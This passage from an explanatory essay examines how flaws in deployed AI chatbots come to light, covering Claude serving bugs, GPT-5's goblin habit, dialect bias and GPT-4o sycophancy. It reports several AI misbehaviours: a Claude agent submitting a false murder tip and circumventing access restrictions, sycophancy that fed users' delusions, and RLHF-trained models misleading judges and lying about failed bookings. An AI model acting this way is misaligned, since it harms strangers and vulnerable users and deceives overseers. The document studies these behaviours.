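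Meta's reputation seems to have hastened Galactica's withdrawal. Taylor thought that people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election, and that a company with a less controversial past could have survived the criticism. A demo is also easy to withdraw because few people depend on it. Meta withdrew only the demo and left the model available to researchers, any of whom could already have had a copy.

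Embarrassment can have less effect on a company when withdrawing its product would be expensive. Microsoft was using Bing's chatbot to challenge Google in web search, and it restricted the chatbot instead of shutting it down. Similarly, Google later kept Gemini's text chatbot running.

### Did these flaws have to reach the public?

Some developers argue that they can't find such flaws without releasing the product. After Roose's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft claimed more modestly that it could not improve the product "solely in the lab". In May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing and feedback critical to Bing's success.

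Independent evidence supports the modest claim. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender biases from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software called mosques and synagogues "churches". Taylor also told Lambert that his team had released the Galactica demo partly to find out what people would ask such a model.

But in most of the cases above, someone had seen signs of trouble before the wide release. Sydney's hostility appeared during the test in India. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. A year after Galactica's launch, Taylor wrote that his overstretched team had put out a base model "without checks", although it knew what the criticisms would be (statement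 reposted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI's staff had thought the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed off. Grok may be an exception, since no early warning about its update is publicly known.

The limited trial in India had already produced evidence of the problem, but Microsoft lacked someone to read it. Scott could fairly reply that the trial was not a laboratory, because real users found the problem there, but that undermines the case for the wider release. The developers' stronger argument, that only a full public launch could have revealed these flaws, is wrong for Sydney and looks weak for Galactica and GPT-4o.

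The public mostly added proof and pressure. Companies can easily overrule a few testers with a vague worry, especially when other measures look good, but they can't easily overrule thousands of people with screenshots.

The early signs don't prove that each company should have known better. Staff probably raise worries before many launches, and journalists later report the ones that come true. If nine warnings in ten come to nothing, a manager who ignores one is not necessarily careless, but nobody has published the actual proportion for any of these companies. Still, checking a warning often takes little time. Microsoft could have held a few dozen long conversations with Bing before February, and an academic could have checked Galactica's citations in an afternoon.

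### Flaws missing from the record

All of these cases are known because somebody eventually caught the flaw, so they can't show what share of flaws users catch. If companies released 100 flawed updates in a year, and users caught ten within days and never noticed the other ninety, the press would report the same ten flaws as it would if there had been no others.

The research on everyday auditing has the same limitation. Shen and colleagues began with well-known examples and searched news sites and social media for more, ending up with fifteen. Li and colleagues chose four prominent cases with many tweets. At least three of the four led to some change or official intervention, but that doesn't show how often users' complaints succeed in general.

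Recent news has the same bias, because a flawed feature that nobody complains about doesn't make the news. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reported that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Instagram a week. Readers who see only such stories could easily overestimate how quickly companies remove flawed features.

The selection also weakens the list of seven features. If every famous flaw is easy to capture in a screenshot, that may be because screenshots help people catch flaws, or because journalists prefer stories with pictures. The less famous cases help a little, since the cropped women, Portrait AI and Sydney's first months in India were all visible to users but lacked a large audience for a long time. But they too are known only because someone eventually noticed.

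A developer could use its own records to better measure what public detection misses. It could list the flaws its staff found in versions already in use and count how many of them users had already reported. If users had reported 5 of 50, public detection would have missed most of the flaws on the list. The count would still leave out flaws that neither group had found.

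## Which flaws do users fail to notice?

Users can miss a flaw because it comes and goes, grows slowly, or shows only when someone compares many people's answers, or because nobody is reviewing what the model does. In some of the cases below, users sensed trouble but couldn't tell what was wrong.

### Three bugs that came and went

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. The bugs were in the servers and software that run the model, not in the model itself, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarises the post-mortem Anthropic published that September.

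One bug, which involved the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, presumably ones set up for texts of a different length. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reports that the bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It grew worse from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

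Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. The setting caused errors as models generated tokens (words or parts of words), so some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier notice of faults in the two Opus models that lasted 56.5 hours, probably caused by the same bug.

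The last bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability. A routine called top-k then keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and the software picks from those. Anthropic used an approximate version of this routine, which gives up some accuracy for speed. The compiler mistranslated it, so the most probable token could be left off the list. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

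By late August, developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. At first these looked like normal variation. The bugs affected different models on different dates and had different symptoms, and most users had no trouble. Anthropic described the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The usual level of complaints was probably already high, because Claude had also had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August, according to Todd Underwood, the company's head of reliability.

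A user who suspected a fault would have struggled to confirm it. Suppose a bug spoils 1 request in 100 at random. Someone who retries after a bad answer will get a good one 99 times in 100 and reasonably assume the first was a fluke. An engineer who repeats the request ten times has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even at the peak rate of 16 percent, ten attempts would all succeed about one time in six. If the routing instead kept each user on the same server, a few people would have had bad answers all day while their colleagues had none, which would have been just as confusing.

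Some users guessed that Anthropic was deliberately limiting the model or had quietly replaced it. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, but users may be unable to tell a bug from a switch to a cheaper model.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline as well. The company said it would make them more sensitive and run them in more places, which suggests that they had not been sensitive enough and had run in too few places. An example with invented numbers shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model without the bug gets 80 percent of them right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points. A bug that halves the chance of a right answer on 1 percent of requests would lower the score by only 0.4 points, too little to stand out from chance variation.

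If the bug affected 16 percent of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and the test would probably reveal it. But the test would have to run during the affected hours and go through the same servers as users' requests, since an evaluation sent straight to a test server can't detect a routing error.

Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which check that one piece of code gives a known right answer. He thought Anthropic was just relying more on evaluations. The criticism is sound for the compiler bug, because finding the *k* largest numbers in a list is arithmetic, and a program can check the result without judging any prose. It is less relevant to the routing error, where each server may have worked exactly as designed.

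Users' reports eventually exposed the bugs. The oldest, the routing error, had been present for about four weeks when Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September. Anthropic fixed that error by 4 September. On 9 September it announced that it had resolved two bugs, thanked users for their detailed reports and said it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it said it had found the causes of all the reported problems.

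Claude Code had similar problems in March 2026 despite the promised changes. But those faults were in the product's code and instructions, so better server tests might not have helped.

### How goblins spread through GPT-5

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that users had complained about the model being oddly overfamiliar rather than about the creatures. Staff then checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words, and they found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

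No individual user could have measured that rise. OpenAI did not publish how common the word "goblin" was, but suppose it appeared in 1 answer in 10,000 before the change and 2.75 in 10,000 afterwards. Someone who read 20 answers a day would have seen it about once every 500 days before and about once every 180 days after. That person might easily not have seen it at all during the period, and would have had no reason to object to a single "little goblin" in an otherwise good answer.

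Suppose OpenAI counts the word in a million answers, and the number of answers containing it rises from 100 to 275. If the answers are independent, the first figure would typically vary by about 10 by chance, so the increase is unmistakable. The same evidence was in users' conversations, but it was spread across so many of them that only a count could reveal the increase.

The count didn't lead to a fix because OpenAI did not find the goblins especially alarming in November. They became more frequent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time both users and staff noticed. OpenAI then broke the count down by the style users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" style, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times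 as often as other responses.

The system prompt explained part of this, but it didn't mention goblins and couldn't explain why the habit was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at the training, using Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

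OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also increased without it, by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce answers with and without the prompt, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Training on the model's own writing probably made this worse. During reinforcement learning, the model produced playful answers, and the highly rated ones often contained creatures. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. A model trained on these examples mentions creatures more readily and so produces more such examples for later training. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

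OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had already started by then, and that model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. Employees noticed at once when they tried it in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

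The habit of mentioning goblins lasted at least five months, from the release of GPT-5.1 until OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI thinks it may have begun earlier. This habit did little harm, but a training reward could spread a worse one in the same way, such as a slight tendency to recommend one brand or play down a medical risk, and users would be less likely to joke about it online.

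### Bias that shows only in comparison

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model recommends interviews for 60 percent of applicants who write in standard American English, but only 50 percent of equally qualified applicants who write in African American English. A rejected applicant from the second group sees only their own result. Since 40 percent of the first group are also rejected, the applicant can't tell whether dialect affected the decision.

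A matched-prompt test provides the comparison that users lack. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in the person's dialect, name, race or sex, sends both to the model and compares the answers. To test dialect, the prompts might express the same meaning as "he be working late" in one and "he usually works late" in the other. If the answers differ consistently, the changed wording must be the cause.

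One pair is not enough to show the bias, because a model can answer even the same prompt differently each time. With the invented figures above, a single pair would favour the standard English applicant 30 percent of the time, favour the other applicant 20 percent of the time, and show no difference half the time. An applicant who tried it once could easily reach the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 pairs, the bias would be clear, because the expected gap of ten percentage points is well above the margin of error of about four.

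Some users have made rough comparisons of this kind. People asked Gemini for pictures of white people and then of Black people, and David Heinemeier Hansson could question his Apple Card limit because he knew his wife's. Most people don't have a counterpart to compare themselves with.

In the "matched guise" method, which linguists have used for decades, listeners hear recordings of the same message in different dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They inserted a text in African American or standard English into an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. In other prompts, they named the person's race instead of quoting a text.

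Most of the models associated African American English with more negative traits than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since the 1930s. The models were more favourable when the prompt stated the person's race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this gap was especially wide for models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training had apparently taught them to speak well of Black people when race was mentioned, but had not removed the associations triggered by dialect. A user who checked GPT-4 for racism by asking it about Black people would therefore have found little wrong.

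ChatGPT, which first ran on GPT-3.5, had been public for about sixteen months when Hofmann and colleagues published their findings on this prejudice. Researchers found it because they were looking for it, and it has no known end date.

In the closest follow-up, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models with downloadable weights. They wrote each of 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English and two Nigerian varieties, and asked the models to complete descriptions of the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. Negative adjectives were typically about 17 percent more probable after African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. When the speaker was a possible roommate, all ten models gave negative adjectives a higher probability after African American English.

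The effect is real but small. As a check, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or liking blue. This also shifted the probabilities, and dialect shifted them only modestly more. The results for Nigerian Pidgin are harder to interpret. "Corrupt" became much more probable for a tenant who used it, but so did some favourable words, and both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable for a roommate. Perhaps this was partly because the models processed Pidgin poorly, as it was rare in their training data. The study measured word probabilities, not decisions, so it can't show that any tenant would lose a flat.

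How a question is posed also affects how much bias a model shows. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models showed more bias against African American English when they saw both versions of a tweet together than when they rated each alone. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants creates this kind of comparison, and the applicants never see it. Contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, the study found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, so models are not always less biased when an identity is stated openly than when it is only implied.

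Other matched-prompt tests find no bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, descriptions of patients in pain. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied with a name. They used two names for each group to avoid mistaking one name's effect for the whole group's.

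Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. At a 5 percent significance threshold, they would have expected about 69 false alarms even if no model were biased. After they corrected for this, no significant difference across the models remained. They also measured how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again, because a difference between two patients means little if it is no larger than this variation.

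The evidence is strong for ratings of pain, where any differences were less than one point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker for opioids, since one of the two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended them. These findings don't contradict the dialect studies, because a model may associate a way of speaking with unflattering traits and still give a sound answer to a structured medical question about a patient with a particular name.

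None of these follow-ups tested the strongest models of late 2026. The follow-ups make it plausible that today's chatbots have a hidden dialect bias, but how large it is and how often it changes a decision remain unknown.

### A false tip that nobody saw

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software, may take many steps that no person looks at, whereas in an ordinary chat someone reads each answer. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips, and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none.

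Claude submitted the false tip during a test, not in a public release. Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No user had asked for the tip or was there to see the model submit it.

The police did not notice the false tip either; it never reached them, and the website's records listed it as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. That period includes the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it.

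Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given.

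A fault in a released agent could go unnoticed in the same way. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel will check the booking but probably not every form the agent filled in. The person harmed may be a stranger who doesn't know that an AI was involved and so has nobody to complain to.

### Matching the instrument to the fault

| Kind of fault | Case | Duration | What exposed it | Suitable instrument |
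|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | Three bugs in Claude | About a month | Users' reports | Continuous quality tests on the live service |
| Gradual habit | Goblins in GPT-5 models | At least five months | Remarks by staff and users, then word counts | Word audits |
| Difference between groups | Dialect prejudice | No known end | Researchers' experiments | Matched prompts |
| Action with no user watching | False tip, during testing | One act, reported after 81 days | Anthropic's disclosure | Logs of actions |

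A continuous quality test sends questions with known answers through the live service. Easy questions suit this better than hard ones. If a working model fails 1 easy question in 1,000 and a bug ruins 1 percent of all answers, failures rise from about 1 to about 11 in 1,000, which is much easier to see than a drop of less than a point on a difficult exam. The developer should also score each type of chip separately, because an average would dilute a fault in one type. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three. Easy questions may still miss a decline in which answers remain correct but get worse in other ways.

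Live checks are useful for behaviour as well as for bugs. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acting as agents handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. A model's test score can therefore be a poor guide to its live behaviour.

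In a word audit, the developer compares how often each word appears in the old and new versions' answers. OpenAI checked "goblin" because a researcher had happened to see it in a few answers, but a program can compare every word and list the largest changes. Somebody still has to read the examples, because the news also changes people's vocabulary and some suspicious words turn out to be legitimate, as OpenAI found with most of its models' uses of "frog". An audit of single words would also miss a habit such as overfamiliarity, which has no fixed vocabulary.

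Matched prompts reveal differences only in how a chatbot responds to the details a tester thinks to vary. The tester also has to repeat the test for each version in use. Young and Matthews found that the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings, so a tester who finds no flaw in one configuration can infer little about another.

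An agent's logs are useful only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that set, which had happened in January.

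Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again but no others as severe. The result depends on which signs the first scan looked for and on Claude's judgement of its own kind of behaviour. Searching users' conversations this way would also raise privacy questions that tests do not.

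Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions can escape all these instruments until the conditions occur.

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it by sending fixed questions, counting the words in its answers or varying the dialect of a prompt, but only the developer can read its logs. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their website's records for 81 days and looked for it only after Anthropic told them it was there.

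## What happens when users like the flaw?

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to the version of GPT-4o it had released in late March, known internally as GG. GG flattered people too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's complaint that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic applied to GG as well as its successor. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

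GG then seems to have remained the default for another 100 days. In its release notes, OpenAI lists only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5's launch on 7 August, an instruction about when to generate images. It may have made other changes, but any it made did not end the flattery. In OpenAI's own test that August, the latest GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model.

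### The warnings from March to November

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to investigate, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar". GG came out only late that month, so some of the senders had probably been using a version older than GG.

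OpenAI did not know how widespread such conversations were. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

In June, The New York Times described several users whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed delusions, and Georgetown Law summarised the cases in its July brief. ChatGPT told one man he was living in a false reality and should give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, fell in love with a chatbot persona and later died in a confrontation with police. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce "existing, negative behavior".

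In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (2025). After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By the end of November, it faced five wrongful-death suits, and The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

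These cases do not show how much of the harm ChatGPT caused. Some of the people may already have been falling ill, and a newspaper looking for crises will miss the users ChatGPT calmed down. But ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. Answers like this plausibly made some delusions worse.

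It is hard to say when OpenAI accepted that there was a flaw. If the March emails convinced it, its response took more than four months. If it was convinced only by the later reports, much of that time was a delay in detecting the flaw. Either way, OpenAI took months to deal with this flaw, whereas it had withdrawn the April update within five days.

### Why the harm was hard to see

The April update praised absurd business plans, so one screenshot was enough to embarrass OpenAI, but a delusion can grow out of messages that each look harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise chatbots for users' well-being, describes reports of people who told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure of what they were experiencing. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation and did not suggest a mundane explanation. Relatives who later read the conversations saw that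 the user had taken ordinary words of support as confirmation.

OpenAI has also written that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". In its post-mortem on the April update, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

The users best placed to report a flaw often believed what the chatbot had told them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, without exposing users' text to the researchers. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Where the risk was moderate or severe, it usually grew as the conversation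 went on, and users rarely checked Claude's claims against reality. In about 50 cases, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and often to have acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

The people at risk were also a small share of users. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use was harmful, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. But it means harm could be concentrated among OpenAI's most loyal customers, whose frequent use would look like a success in its daily use figures.

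### What OpenAI's estimates can and cannot show

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

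Figures this small depend heavily on the detector's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others, which is about 500 people. It reports a rate of 0.09 percent, and more than half of the people it flags are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its estimates might change considerably.

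Even a perfect count of users with signs of psychosis or mania would not show whether ChatGPT caused them. Both conditions existed before chatbots, and among 800 million people many would show signs of them in any week. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with, for example, similar people who did not use it, or with themselves before and after a change of model. OpenAI reported how much less often its newer model gave undesirable answers, but not whether fewer users showed signs of illness as a result.

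The estimates also do not cover the spring, when most users were talking to GPT-4o, because OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had become the default in August.

Even rare failures matter on a service this large. If the chatbot answered badly in only 1 percent of those estimated 560,000 cases, then each week 5,600 people who might be psychotic or manic would get a bad answer.

### Do people prefer advice that flatters them?

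Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that users tended to rate bad advice favorably rather than notice it and mark it down. They first tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on questions about personal matters. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. The forum had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

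Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

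Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they were not knowingly choosing pleasant answers over honest ones. One of the three experiments, added after Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), tested whether it mattered who seemed to be giving the advice. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably not protect them.

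The experiments compared approving answers with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The researchers also measured intentions after a single conversation, not what people did over months.

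Ratings from ordinary use show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted, because many of them regretted it and said so.

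This pattern suggests the ratings depended on whether users had recognised the harm. A user who regrets a message to a former partner can mark the conversation down, while one who now believes a conspiracy theory is grateful for the help. The data cannot prove this because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### What training on approval can teach a model

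Two papers had described the danger of training on approval before OpenAI's April update. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. They trained small models this way and paid people to judge the answers, plus a bonus for correct judgments. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long text and ten to assess a computer program.

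One model learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. After the training, human judges' approval of its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. The judges accepted 46.7 percent of its wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent afterwards. The models in the study had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple checks people usually make but failed harder ones.

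The judges were short of time, and the models were far weaker than today's, so these percentages would not apply to a current chatbot. But the experiment used an ordinary training method and a widely accepted source of preferences, and nobody had set out to make the models misleading.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained a small model on ratings from simulated users, played by another model. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug abuse. In another, they wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the habit and telling users the booking had succeeded.

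The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

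Average ratings would not expose such a model either. Suppose the 2 percent give a thumbs-up to 50 percent of honest answers and 90 percent of encouraging ones, while everyone else's ratings stay the same. If the model starts encouraging the 2 percent, its overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points (2 percent of the 40-point difference), so the harmful version would look slightly better in an A/B test. The April update, by contrast, flattered people who did not want flattery, and they complained.

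Attempts to prevent the manipulation worked poorly. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful examples from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began talking users out of their trips. The new behavior was harder to detect, because advice to reconsider a trip can be sincere.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed the vulnerable ones to approve of harmful answers. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Real users seldom tell a chatbot that they are gullible, though one with a memory may learn a good deal about them.

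A newer test gave a less alarming result. Many developers train a chatbot against a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting these answers did not noticeably change the share that took over the user's judgement. The preference model lacked the strong bias towards such answers that users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably protect against them. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

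### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

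Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent said the writer depended on it for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional called the model's sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

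The posts came from 381 accounts, so they can't show what most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users wanted. In April, too, OpenAI had acted on complaints from people who may have been a minority. Both times, the people who complained could describe the problem in a single post. People GPT-4o was harming were less likely to campaign against it, because some of them were among those who valued it most.

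OpenAI tried to make the restored model safer without taking it away again. In September, it began moving sensitive conversations to other models, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This protected some vulnerable users, but others could be switched to a different model mid-conversation against their choice.

The company also had a commercial reason to satisfy the protesters. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that competition had never been so intense, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

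On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that the complaints had helped it give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 a better personality and more adjustable warmth. The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's appeal because free users could not choose the model. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1 percent could still be several hundred thousand people.

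OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models would remain available to developers through the API. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024, before GG. Outside researchers can therefore no longer test the model that so many people loved and that featured in so many reports of delusion.

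### May adults choose a chatbot that flatters them?

The protesters had a serious argument. Many had used GPT-4o for months and described benefits in their own lives. One commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese- and English-speaking users, wrote that its warmth and understanding had "changed my daily life". Adults choose their friends, therapists and novels partly because they enjoy them, and OpenAI has said it wants to follow "the principle of treating adults like adults".

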